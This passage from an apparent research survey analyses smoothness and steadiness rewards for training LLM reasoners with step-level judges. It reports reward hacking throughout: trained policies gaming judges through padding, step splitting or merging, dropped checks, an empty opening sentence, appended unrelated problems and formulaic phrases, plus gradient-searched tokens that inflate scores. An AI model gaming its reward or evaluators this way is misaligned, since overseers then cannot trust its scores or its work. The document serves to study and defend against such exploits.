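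In the second row, the score climbs through 0.63 and 0.79 to 1 as long as the policy makes no slip, and drops to 0 if it makes one. In the third row, the score sinks through 0.37 and 0.21 to 0 unless the policy finds the insight, in which case the score jumps to 1. So right solutions have steadier scores than wrong ones in the second row and less steady scores in the third, even though the judge is perfectly calibrated in both. This may partly explain why the correlations in the previous section vary so much, although most of those studies measured the policy's certainty about its next word rather than a forecast of success.

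### What lowers the expected movement

With a calibrated judge, the expected movement falls only if the judge starts more certain or ends less certain.

Assuming the judge still ends certain, a policy that improves from a 50% success rate to 90% lowers the expected movement from 0.25 to 0.09, but so does one that falls from 50% to 10%. On hard problems, a movement penalty works against learning, because improving from 10% to 30% raises the expected movement from 0.09 to 0.21.

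The judge ends less certain if the solution gives it little evidence. If it starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.4 or 0.6, the expected movement is only 0.01. PROGRS calculates its penalty from the judge's scores without adding the true outcome as a final entry, so any uncertainty left at the end never counts as movement. If the outcome were added, every trajectory would end at 0 or 1, and staying uncertain would no longer reduce the expected movement.

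A real judge's confidence may move more than the identity allows. Augenblick and Rabin show that independent noise with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the expected gap between movement and the fall in uncertainty at each change. The four-continuation estimates described earlier had a σ of 0.25. Noise of that size adds 0.125 per change, so two changes add as much movement as a calibrated judge should show over a whole solution.

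Language models can also overreact to evidence. Akke and colleagues had five models choose experiments in batches, using seven datasets from chemistry, biology and materials science. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how strongly they believed in each option. At every stage, the beliefs moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified, even after a correction for measurement noise. Augenblick and Rabin found that human forecasts of geopolitical events also moved too much, by about 20%.

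But models can also underreact. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether a model's current belief predicts the direction of its next change. According to Akke and colleagues, its results show models holding on to their initial views when they forecast events or reviewed papers. A judge with that problem would look steadier than it should.

### When the information arrives

The identity applies to squared changes from one score to the next. Most smoothness rewards use other measures, such as the variance of all the scores or the spread within short windows, and those measures depend on when the judge learns the outcome.

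Suppose a judge starts at 0.5 and then scores six steps. Its score stays at 0.5 until one step settles whether the solution will succeed, then goes to 1 or 0 and stays there. The starting value counts toward the movement but isn't one of the six step scores.

| Step that settles the outcome | Squared movement | Variance of the six scores | Average variance in windows of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
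| 4 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.056 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.035 | 0.028 |

The judge ends equally well informed in every row, but the variance ranges from 0 to 0.063. Moving the decisive step from fifth to fourth removes the penalty within windows, because the jump then falls between two windows. A policy could therefore lower either kind of variance by reordering its work, without becoming more accurate.

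Economists have studied a similar problem in entertainment. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) works out how a novelist or sports league should release information to a rational audience. In the paper's model, the novelist or league has a fixed "budget of variance" to spread over time. As long as the audience eventually learns the outcome, this budget is fixed for the same reason as the 0.25 above. A period is suspenseful if the audience's beliefs are likely to change a lot in the next one, and surprising if they have just changed a lot.

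To create the most suspense, the designer should spread the budget evenly. In a four-chapter mystery whose hero is at first equally likely to be guilty or innocent, the reader's belief in the likelier verdict should be 0.75 after the first chapter, then about 0.85, 0.93 and 1. Each later chapter may contain a twist that makes the other verdict likelier. The chance of a twist in the second chapter is about 15%, and it would lower belief in the verdict that had been likelier from 0.75 to 0.15. Later twists are rarer and larger.

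A smoothness reward aims, roughly, to minimize suspense and surprise, which Ely and colleagues show are lowest when the audience learns everything at once. A penalty on the absolute size of each change in confidence is also lowest in that case. A single jump from 0.5 to certainty incurs a penalty of 0.5, while going through 0.25 or 0.75 first incurs 0.625 on average. Such a penalty would discourage a policy from letting the judge learn gradually, which is awkward for a reward meant to improve step-by-step reasoning.

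An author who puts a twist in every book can't keep surprising readers, because they come to expect it. Similarly, if a policy starts making its wrong solutions look like its right ones, a calibrated judge has to become less confident in both. A frozen judge like the one in PROGRS can't adjust.

### Scores that the identity doesn't cover

The identity requires every score to forecast the same event. A PRM trained to check individual steps scores a different claim each time, so its next score can be predictably higher or lower than the current one. If the third step of a problem is usually the hard one, we should expect the score to drop there.

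The distinction matters for the flamingo scores, 0.99, 0.23, 0.68 and 0.94. They are verdicts on separate steps, so we can't use their movement to assess the judge. If they were forecasts, we would have good reason to doubt it. Their squared changes add up to about 0.85, while a calibrated forecast that starts at 0.99 has an expected movement of at most 0.0099. Since movement is never negative, such a forecast can reach 0.85 no more than about 1.2% of the time.

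The identity also requires scores with a fixed range. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a quantity can take any value, a rational forecaster's estimates of it can be very likely to follow even the most erratic path. The identity therefore doesn't limit how much the log-probabilities in MAXS can move, and it doesn't apply to the entropy in ETR either.

Confidence in the known right answer behaves differently again, because we should expect it to rise. Suppose a calibrated forecast is at p and the next score is q. A solution with score q turns out right with probability q, so high scores are overrepresented among the solutions that end up right. In that group, the average next score is

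(average of q²)/p = p + (variance of q)/p,

which is above p whenever the next step carries any information. Among wrong solutions, the average falls. One of Augenblick and Rabin's examples has two equally likely possibilities and clues that point to the true one three times out of four. Averaged over every case, the belief in the first possibility stays at 0.5. But the average belief in whichever possibility is *true* goes from 0.5 to 0.625 after one clue and 0.7 after two. PACR follows the policy's belief in the right answer, so its expectation of a rise is consistent with the martingale property.

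### Why sums of changes cancel and variance doesn't

A designer can reward changes in the score without penalising fluctuation by adding up the changes with their signs. If the flamingo judge had started at 0.5, its changes would be +0.49, −0.76, +0.45 and +0.26, for a total of 0.44. This is the last score minus the first, 0.94 − 0.5. The sum *telescopes* because each score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so adding a drop and a recovery in the middle would not change the total.

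Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, prove the general result. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ determines how much future rewards count, and with γ = 1 the formula is a simple difference. For a reasoning policy, s is the question and the text so far, and Φ can be the judge's score. Adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, even if the judge is badly wrong.

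*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that in tasks of finite length, the potential must be zero once the task is over. For the flamingo solution, this means subtracting the final 0.94, which leaves −0.5. Every other solution to the same question also gets −0.5, whatever its scores. Without this subtraction, the policy still gets a reward for the judge's final confidence. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) presents its reward as potential-based, but the sum for a complete response reduces to the judge's bonus for the final response, so a policy can still gain by ending in a way the judge scores highly.

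If GRPO uses one total reward per solution, correct shaping has no effect, because it adds the same constant to every solution in the group and the constant cancels when they are compared. Shaping can help only if the algorithm assigns the differences to particular steps. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models that use tools, rewards the change in a probe's correctness after a tool call. Because the method applies this reward to whole groups and trajectories under GRPO's normalisation, *TACO* presents the theorem as an argument for the method's soundness and doesn't claim that the best policy stays the same.

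A critic also changes during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee doesn't directly apply if the potential changes together with the policy. The scores still cancel as long as the judge subtracts the same score it added one step earlier, which happens if it scores the whole solution before its next update.

A penalty on variance doesn't telescope, because a drop in confidence and a later recovery both increase the variance instead of canceling out. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without more knowledge of the task, any added reward for moving between states may change the best policy unless it is potential-based. This can happen even with a perfectly calibrated judge.

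Suppose a policy can solve a problem in two ways. The first method succeeds 60% of the time and produces working the judge can check, so the judge gives a score of 0.6 after the first step and then 1 or 0. The second succeeds 50% of the time and produces nothing the judge can check, so both scores are 0.5. The reward is 1 for a right answer, minus half the standard deviation of the two scores.

| Method | Success rate | Average standard deviation | Average reward |
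|---|---|---|---|
| Shows its working | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Gives nothing to check | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The less accurate method now earns more. If the penalty uses variance instead of standard deviation, this reversal happens only when the penalty's weight is above about 1.7. Adding the sum of score changes to the outcome reward would keep the first method ahead, even without the final subtraction, because a calibrated judge's last score averages 0.6 for that method and 0.5 for the other.

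## Ways to earn a steady score without better reasoning

A policy could raise its smoothness reward in at least five ways without improving its mathematics:

- committing to an answer in the first line,
- writing steps that say little,
- leaving out checks and corrections that make confidence dip,
- pushing every score close to the maximum, where there is little room for variation,
- splitting, merging or padding steps.

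These routes are deductions from published formulas, and each formula permits some of them and blocks others. If a separate judge supplies the scores, whether a route works also depends on how that judge reacts to the text, which can't be determined from the formula alone.

### Committing to an answer early

CoVo rewards a policy for favouring its final answer at as many checks as possible. If the policy gives 24 as its answer in the first line and never changes it, every later check counts towards consistency and the volatility is zero, whether or not 24 is correct. The same tactic works on PROGRS if the judge's score stays constant after the early answer, since a constant score of 0.7 earns more than one that rises from 0.4 to 0.95.

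In PACR, Yoon and colleagues block early commitment to a wrong answer by measuring confidence in the right answer, which should fall when the policy commits to a different one. This requires an answer key.

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, penalize solutions with flat confidence without using an answer key. They divide each solution into 32 equal stretches, average the policy's entropy within each, and divide these averages by the solution's overall average. They then rank the solutions to a problem by variance across stretches (higher is better) and by the difference between neighbouring stretches (lower is better), and multiply the two ranks to get the final score. A solution in which the policy is equally sure throughout ranks last for variance, so its score is low.

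But a policy could also raise its score under this formula by hedging through the first half of a solution and writing confidently through the second. Suppose the rescaled entropy falls from 2 to 0. If it falls gradually, the variance is about 0.35. If it stays at 2 for the first half and then drops to 0, the variance is 1. The changes between neighbouring values add up to 2 in both cases, so the two solutions are equally smooth by this measure, and the abrupt one scores higher because its variance is larger.

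### Writing steps that say little

If the reward uses the policy's own probabilities, the policy can easily keep them steady by writing stock phrases, where it can predict nearly every word. CoVo's curiosity bonus for unlikely wording partly blocks this. If a separate judge scores the steps, adding an empty but correct step can raise the average score but not the minimum. *Stop Summation* (2025) recommends using the minimum.

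*StaRPO* (Zhang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) measures the steadiness of the text rather than confidence in it. It represents each step by an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly captures what the step is about, and treats the change from one step to the next as an arrow. One bonus is the average cosine between consecutive arrows, which is highest when they all point the same way. The other, path efficiency, is the straight-line distance from the first step to the last, divided by the length of the path through all the steps.

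A solution that loops back to its starting point earns nothing for path efficiency, because its net distance is zero. But neither bonus rewards longer arrows, so a series of tiny steps in one direction earns both in full, however little each step adds. A two-step solution also has perfect path efficiency whatever it contains, because its path is a single arrow. The cosine bonus may offset this, since it has no second arrow to compare with the first.

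In the *StaRPO* experiments on a game where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, unusually high cosines were associated with repetition and skipped reasoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat very high values as a warning sign, but the bonus as printed in the paper keeps rising with the cosine.

### Leaving out checks

Suppose a policy reaches a result, checks it, and carries on, and the judge scores these three steps 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8. PROGRS gives this window about 0.56. Without the check, both remaining steps score 0.8 and the window gets 0.80. The lower average accounts for 0.10 of the difference and the fluctuation penalty for the other 0.14. In a 12-step solution where all the other steps score 0.8, the check lowers the process score from 0.80 to 0.74.

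Potential-based shaping blocks this route because a dip and the recovery after it cancel out. An outcome reward also discourages it if the check catches enough mistakes.

A penalty aimed at the end of a solution puts final checks at particular risk. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ProSR*, train a model to answer questions about the positions of objects in images. They divide its reasoning into an early, a middle and a late segment, in the ratio 3:4:3, and compare the average entropies of the last two. The penalty is

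late entropy − middle entropy − 0.1,

limited to between 0 and 1 and then multiplied by a weight of 0.1. Smaller rises at the end therefore cost nothing.

Suppose a policy writes 100 tokens of reasoning and uses the last 30 to check its answer. Entropy is 0.3 for the first 70 tokens and 0.6 during the check, and the penalty before weighting is 0.2. The policy can avoid the penalty by deleting the check, or it can keep the check and add ten tokens that confidently restate the answer, with an entropy of 0.1. The added tokens push part of the check into the middle segment and mix the rest with low-entropy text, so the rise in entropy shrinks from 0.3 to about 0.1 and the penalty nearly disappears.

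Gwak and Ritter took solutions with correct final answers and had another language model grade the reasoning for validity, sufficiency, consistency and relevance. With Qwen3-1.7B, the solution selected by their steadiness score lost to a randomly chosen correct one more often than it won, by 7.7 percentage points. With Qwen3-4B, the gap was only 0.5 points. The selected solutions did better on relevance, which covers repetition and detours, but worse on most of the other criteria.

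We would expect this result if the score favoured solutions that omit some of their justification. But more than half the comparisons were ties, and the score also rewards overall variation, so the result can't be attributed to smoothness alone.

### Pushing scores towards the maximum

Scores can't vary much if they are all close to 1. In PROGRS, a window with a mean of 0.7 could contain scores of 1, 1 and 0.1, which would give a fluctuation penalty of about 0.30. With a mean of 0.95, the most uneven scores possible are 1, 1 and 0.85, and the penalty is only 0.08. A policy that finds a style of writing the judge overrates therefore gains from both the higher mean and the smaller penalty.

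Centring partly prevents this, because it cancels the gain if every wrong solution in a group adopts the style and gains the same amount. But a wrong solution that adopts the style before the others still moves ahead of them, and right solutions keep the whole gain.

A policy can't improve its score under Gwak and Ritter's formula by lowering its entropy in the same proportion everywhere. The formula divides by the solution's average entropy, so halving entropy throughout leaves the score unchanged.

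### Splitting, merging and padding steps

A PRM scores a solution only at the boundaries between steps, such as line breaks, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The policy writes those line breaks, so it partly controls when the judge gives a score. It could hide a mistake and its correction by putting both in one long step, with no score in between.

The position of a boundary matters even more in PROGRS, because PROGRS does not penalize a jump between two windows. The table compares five made-up solutions, with semicolons between the windows.

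| Step scores | Plain mean | PROGRS process score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5; 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.9; 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5; 0.9, 0.9, 0.9; 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7; 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.825 |

In the second row, the policy reaches 0.9 one step sooner than in the first. This is better, but the jump now falls inside a window, so that window scores only 0.46 and the process score drops to 0.68.

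The third row adds a filler step to the second row, just before the jump. A judge that forecasts success should give the filler the same score as the step before it, 0.5, because the filler adds no new information. The filler lowers the plain mean, but it raises the process score from 0.68 to 0.77 because it moves the jump one step later, to a window boundary.

Overlapping windows would have prevented this exploit, but Rezaei Ravari and colleagues rejected them as redundant and needing more computation. If a new window started at every step, the first row would score about 0.61 and the second 0.71, so reaching 0.9 sooner would raise the score.

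The last two rows show what happens if the policy adds a closing step that restates its answer and the judge gives that step 0.95. Because a lone final step counts as a full window, the process score rises from 0.70 to 0.825. Half of that gain comes from the higher plain mean and half from the extra weight on the final step.

The gain is smaller in longer solutions. PROGRS solutions average 12 to 18 steps. After 12 steps scored at 0.7, the same closing step raises the process score from 0.70 to 0.75. The closing step must be in a window by itself to have this effect. After 13 steps it makes almost no difference, and after 14 it lowers the score slightly, to 0.69. A policy that always added the closing step would still gain about 0.014 on average across these three lengths.

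Padding can also raise the reward when there is no smoothness term. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tests a reward that includes 0.4 times the share of steps the judge marks correct. A solution with one bad step in four earns 0.30 from this part. If the policy adds six trivial but correct steps, it earns 0.36 without fixing the mistake.

Some formulas make splitting harder. PACR merges any fragment of fewer than five tokens with the step before it, so the policy can't create extra steps from a word or two, but it can still create them from short sentences. Gwak and Ritter's 32 stretches depend only on the solution's length, so extra line breaks make essentially no difference, though padding still changes which words fall in which stretch.

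The number of steps can also change for reasons unrelated to smoothness. *ExpRL* (2026) describes a policy that stopped writing most of its step headings during training with process rewards, mainly because of an interaction with a length penalty.

### How training could find these routes

The policy can learn these methods by trial and error, from the reward alone. It writes several solutions to each problem, and some happen to end with a one-line restatement of the answer. If those solutions score slightly higher than the others, GRPO reinforces them, including the restatement. A closing line also works on many different problems, while a correct argument has to fit the problem at hand, so the small reinforcements of the closing line can add up.

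The incentive to add a closing step is easiest to see when every solution in a group is wrong and only the process scores differ. Suppose four wrong solutions have twelve steps each, all scored 0.7, and one of them adds the closing step. Its process score is 0.75, and the others score 0.70. After centring, the padded solution gets an advantage of +0.0375λ and the others get −0.0125λ. These advantages are small, but no other reward difference in the group offsets them.

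The push is much larger if a designer adds the process score to the outcome reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The padded solution then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as in the flamingo group, where one of the four answers is right. Training would therefore reinforce a wrong solution for its closing line as strongly as it would reinforce the right answer in the flamingo group.

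StaRPO adds its bonuses in this way. Giving both bonuses a smaller weight wouldn't help in a group where every solution is wrong, because the weight cancels in the division. Zhang and colleagues present separating equally poor solutions as a strength of the method. It is one if the steadier wrong solution is closer to being right. Otherwise, the bonus trains the policy to repeat whatever made the solution steady. *CoRPO* (2025) argues more generally that a failed solution should never get a positive advantage, whereas GRPO gives it one whenever its reward is above the group's average.

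All-wrong groups are common. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that they made up nearly 45% of groups early in training and about 35% at the end, even with 16 solutions per problem. If every solution had a one-in-four chance of being correct, only about 1% of groups would be all wrong, so the policy's chance of success must have been far lower on many of the training problems.

Groups where every answer is right have the same weakness, and they become more common as the policy improves. *PAPO* (2026) found that the share of groups with identical outcomes, whether all right or all wrong, rose from about 40% to 69% over training. *CONCUR* (2026) gives the example of a group of eight right answers in which seven have the same secondary score and one scores δ lower. After standardisation, the lower-scoring answer gets −2.47, however small δ is. In such a group, a policy could learn to drop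 a useful check simply because the solution that included it was a little less steady.

Discarding these groups, as *RLVP* (2026) points out DAPO does with both kinds, defeats one reason for adding a process reward, which is to learn from groups where the outcome reward gives no signal. Giving the bonus only to successful solutions has a similar drawback. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a policy that always fails then has nothing to learn from.

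### Why the effect may stay small

If answers can be checked and the process reward has a small weight, these methods may not matter much. In a PROGRS group where half the answers are right, the outcome advantages are +1 and −1. A closing step worth 0.05λ is small compared with that gap unless λ is very large.

The same comparison roughly shows when a check is worth keeping. In the 12-step example, the check lowered the reward by 0.06λ. With λ = 1, it makes up for that loss if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than about 2.3 percentage points, holding the group's averages fixed and using 0.558 as the average process score of wrong solutions. With λ = 0.1, the threshold is only about 0.3 points. A policy would therefore keep only the checks that catch mistakes often enough. That may be reasonable on easy problems, but a check that rarely catches a mistake can still matter when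 a mistake would have serious consequences.

Accuracy also rose in several experiments with these rewards. PROGRS did better on MATH-500 with its fluctuation penalty than without it. When Li and colleagues added only the penalty on late entropy to the outcome reward, average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 64.0% to 66.4%, and the share of solutions with a marked late rise in entropy fell from 17.9% to 5.3%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 45.3% accuracy over four benchmarks with StaRPO, compared with 41.1% with GRPO. If the policies did exploit the steadiness terms, the damage didn't outweigh the benefits on these tests.

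Accuracy can't rule out the milder forms, though. A policy that adds a confident closing line to every solution may be just as accurate as before, and the late entropy in *ProSR* would fall whether the policy reasoned better or merely ended with a restatement. For PROGRS, the number of steps would be more revealing, because solutions with one step more than a multiple of three should have become more common if the policy had learned to add a closing step.

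A small weight on the steadiness bonus also protects less than it seems to if the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, because dividing can enlarge a small bonus. In an experiment in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), subtracting the average without dividing led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards. Subtracting alone would keep a small bonus small, but the steadiest solution in an all-wrong group would still score highest.

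The argument for a small effect is weakest when there is no answer key. Gwak and Ritter give +1 to solutions that agree with the majority answer and −1 to the rest, then adjust the majority's rewards for steadiness by at most 0.05. This adjustment can never lift a minority answer above a majority one. But if all eight solutions agree, they all get the same answer reward, the weight on steadiness cancels almost completely, and which solutions training reinforces depends only on steadiness. Gwak and Ritter note that all eight may agree on a wrong answer.

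Another experiment used random scores in place of the steadiness score. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 25.5% over four benchmarks with majority voting alone, 26.0% with random scores and 27.6% with the steadiness score. The steadiness score may therefore do more than break ties, but the 95% confidence interval for its advantage over random scores narrowly included zero.

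## What happens when models are trained against step-level judges

Several research groups have trained policies on a judge's scores and checked whether accuracy rose along with the scores. None of their rewards includes a smoothness term, and some of their judges score whole responses instead of steps. The experiments still show how policies learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, and we can calculate how some of these exploits would affect a smoothness reward.

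In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three PRMs under increasing pressure. They altered existing solutions, then searched for text that raised the scores, and finally trained policies on the scores. Two of the PRMs, from the Skywork series, predict success, so the reward is the last step's score. The third, from Qwen, is meant to detect wrong steps, so the reward is the lowest step's score.

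### How PRMs score broken reasoning

Tiwari and colleagues changed solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four change the wording but keep the mathematics, and the other four break the reasoning or its connection with the question. For instance, one inserts an unfounded assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20, and another pairs a solution about a man's walk to work with a question about the length of a rope. The table gives the average change in reward.

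| Change | Qwen, 7B | Skywork, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Cut words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Pair with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Wording has almost no effect on either PRM's scores, which is desirable. The Qwen PRM's score also responds strongly to changed numbers and unfounded assumptions. But it hardly changes when the question is removed, and it drops by only about a third when the solution answers a different question, so sound reasoning about the wrong problem can still score well.

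According to the paper's text, Skywork reliably penalises mismatched questions, with a typical drop of about 0.8, while Qwen mostly misses them. But the averages suggest that Qwen penalises them more, and a PRM that usually lowers the score by 0.8 can't have an average drop of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25. It's therefore unclear which PRM handles these questions better, though neither is reliable.

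Smoothness rewards penalize flawed reasoning less when the judge's score barely responds to errors, as with unfounded assumptions. If an error changes the score by only 0.15, the trajectory stays fairly steady and the fluctuation penalty stays small.

### Searching for text that raises the score

Tiwari and colleagues next used the PRMs' gradients to search for token sequences that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They optimised each sequence on eight solutions to AIME 2024 problems and then added it to eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems. These are the results for sequences of 100 tokens.

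| PRM | 2024, before | 2024, after | 2025, before | 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The smallest PRM gave flawed solutions nearly full marks, even on problems not used in the search. The successful sequences consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Small changes to a sequence left the score high, so the attack didn't depend on one exact string.

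The attack failed on the Qwen PRM, and Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the minimum rule protected it, because raising one step's score pushed others down. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the rule. The larger Skywork PRM also resisted most of the attack, even though its reward is the last score. The placement of the tokens also differed. A PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, so tokens at the end can raise the last score but not an earlier low one. For Qwen, the researchers inserted the tokens between the question and the solution instead. On the 2024 problems, the solutions scored lower with the tokens the search found than with no added tokens, so a better search might have done more damage.

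A smoothness term could help against this kind of attack. Suppose a flawed solution scores 0.24 at each of three steps, and the added tokens raise the last score to 0.95. A reward based only on the last score rises by the same amount, but the PROGRS window score rises only from 0.24 to 0.26, because a large penalty for the sudden jump offsets most of the increase in the mean.

The protection depends on where the windows fall. If the solution has 12 steps and the added tokens form a thirteenth, the last window contains only those tokens and the process score rises from 0.24 to 0.38.

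### Two styles that training found

A policy in training has no access to the judge's gradients, so it has to find exploits by trial and error. Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using a PRM's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

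The AIME was so hard for such a small policy that it could solve almost none of the problems at the start, which left GRPO few correct solutions to reinforce. A year's papers contain only 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3% means solving one. The experiment shows that the reward can rise greatly without any gain in accuracy, but a policy that already solved half its problems might have behaved differently.

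The policies trained with the two PRMs wrote in very different styles. The one trained with Skywork wrote elaborate but wrong reasoning. To find out how much of its reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain from training (0.169 of 0.395). They attribute the rest of the gain to content, but accuracy stayed near zero, so that content can't have been much closer to a right answer.

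The policy trained with the Qwen PRM answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematical error, so its lowest step score is perfect. Once every solution in a group is the same sentence, all the rewards are equal and all the advantages are zero, so training cannot correct the policy.

A PRM that forecasts success shouldn't have this weakness. An opening sentence that makes no progress doesn't change the chance of success, which is close to zero for this policy.

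The table shows what the two styles would do to score variance, using made-up scores for the elaborate style.

| Style | Step scores | Standard deviation | Last score | PROGRS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborate, convincing by the end | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Elaborate, convincing throughout | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One empty sentence | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The empty sentence has only one score, so there is no fluctuation to penalize. It would earn the highest possible PROGRS score, so a fluctuation penalty would not discourage it.

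The effect on the elaborate style is harder to predict. Tiwari and colleagues rewarded only the last score and don't report the earlier ones, so their policy could have matched either of the first two rows. A smoothness reward would favour the second row, where the policy has to convince the judge from the first step onward. That could be harder to learn, or it could require only a confident opening.

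### Exploiting a judge that writes out its verdicts

The judge in ScalePRM is a 14-billion-parameter language model that writes "correct" or "incorrect" for each step, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. A second version explains each verdict before giving it. Rahman and colleagues used these judges to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which uses tags to mark the beginning and end of each step.

When the reward was only the judge's final verdict, the policy learned to append a different problem that it could already solve. In one example, the question asks how many minutes a woman's morning walk takes, and the right answer is 204. The policy answered 2.5, the speed it had calculated, and then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2. The judge gave this response a reward of 1.0. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on MATH-500 and the AIME then fell to nearly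 zero.

This exploit could raise a smoothness reward substantially. Suppose the failed attempt gets step scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, for a PROGRS score of 0.35. If the policy appends three easy steps and the judge scores each of them 0.95, the second window scores 0.95, with no deduction because its step scores don't vary. The average of the two windows is then 0.65.

Rahman and colleagues stopped the appending by rewarding only responses with a single answer and nothing after it. They then added the step verdicts to the reward, which led to new exploits.

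One of these rewards was the mixture described earlier, with a weight of 0.4 on the share of steps that the judge marks correct. Under this reward, the policy split its work into more and more steps. At training step 80, it solved a number-base problem in 19 steps. By training step 270, it took 39 steps to reach the same correct answer, and in the first it wrote only that it needed to understand the problem and the notation. This reward led to the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

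The longer solution probably earned nothing extra on that problem. If the judge marks every step correct, 39 out of 39 scores the same as 19 out of 19. Splitting steps raises the score only when some steps are wrong, because the wrong steps then make up a smaller share of the total. The policy seems to have learned the habit on problems where it raised the score and then applied it everywhere, much as the previous section suggested for a closing line that restates the answer.

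A second reward, *selective advantage*, reinforces only the correct steps of good solutions and discourages only the wrong steps of bad ones. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer. The judge had trouble with long solutions and marked few of their steps wrong. This is a problem for smoothness rewards because a judge that overlooks errors in long solutions will also score those solutions more steadily.

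A third reward led the policy to do the opposite and put its whole solution into a single step. This reward gives each correct step 1/K, where K is the number of steps in the solution, so ten correct steps and one correct step both add up to 1. But the method subtracts the group's average step reward from each step's reward before adding them up. If that average is 0.1, the ten-step solution gets 10 × (0.1 − 0.1) = 0 at its first step, while the one-step solution gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Dividing both by the spread of the step rewards doesn't change which is larger. The judge usually marked the first part of the merged step correct, so the policy received the reward.

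These last two exploits are the closest experimental evidence that policies split and merge steps to influence a reward. In both, the policy changed how many steps it wrote because the reward formula depended on that number. PROGRS also depends on where steps begin and end, but it gives a policy much less incentive to change them. In the examples from the previous section, always adding a confident closing step gains a policy only about 0.014 on average.

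ScalePRM is also evidence that training on a judge's verdict can work. With the format rules in place, training against the version that explains its verdicts raised a policy's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%. Training with the answer key raised it to 43.9%. The policy could already solve many of the problems, and the judge was twice its size, so the policy had more chances to earn the reward without exploiting the judge than the small policy on the AIME did.

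### A collapse that comes late

A policy can improve for a long time before it starts to exploit the judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) has a language model answer a general question about each solution, such as "Is the answer correct?", and uses the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. The judge sees the whole solution but no answer key. In the main experiment, the policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, judged its own solutions.

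On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, close to the result of training with the right answers. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training well past that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy dropped sharply. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or including phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

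If training had stopped at the peak, there would have been no sign of the problem. Other short experiments have the same limitation, including CoVo's single pass through its training data.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the judgements of four different models. The reward changed more smoothly during training, but accuracy collapsed in the same way, because the policy found phrases that most of the judges accepted. Averaging removes errors that differ from judge to judge and leaves the ones they share. Averaging a single judge's scores likewise makes them steadier without correcting a consistent mistake.

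The collapse doesn't depend on the way GRPO enlarges small differences in reward, since Rentschler and Roberts subtract the group's average reward but don't divide by its standard deviation. A frozen judge wasn't the cause either, because the judge changed along with the policy. But unlike a critic, it wasn't trained to predict real outcomes. When the judge was given the right answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

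Another of their experiments is more encouraging about judging the reasoning itself. The policy saw the right answer along with each question during training, but a random answer during the test. Policies rewarded for correctness had learned to justify whatever answer they saw. A policy whose judge instead checked whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer solved more than 80% of the test problems.

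### Judges that reason before they score

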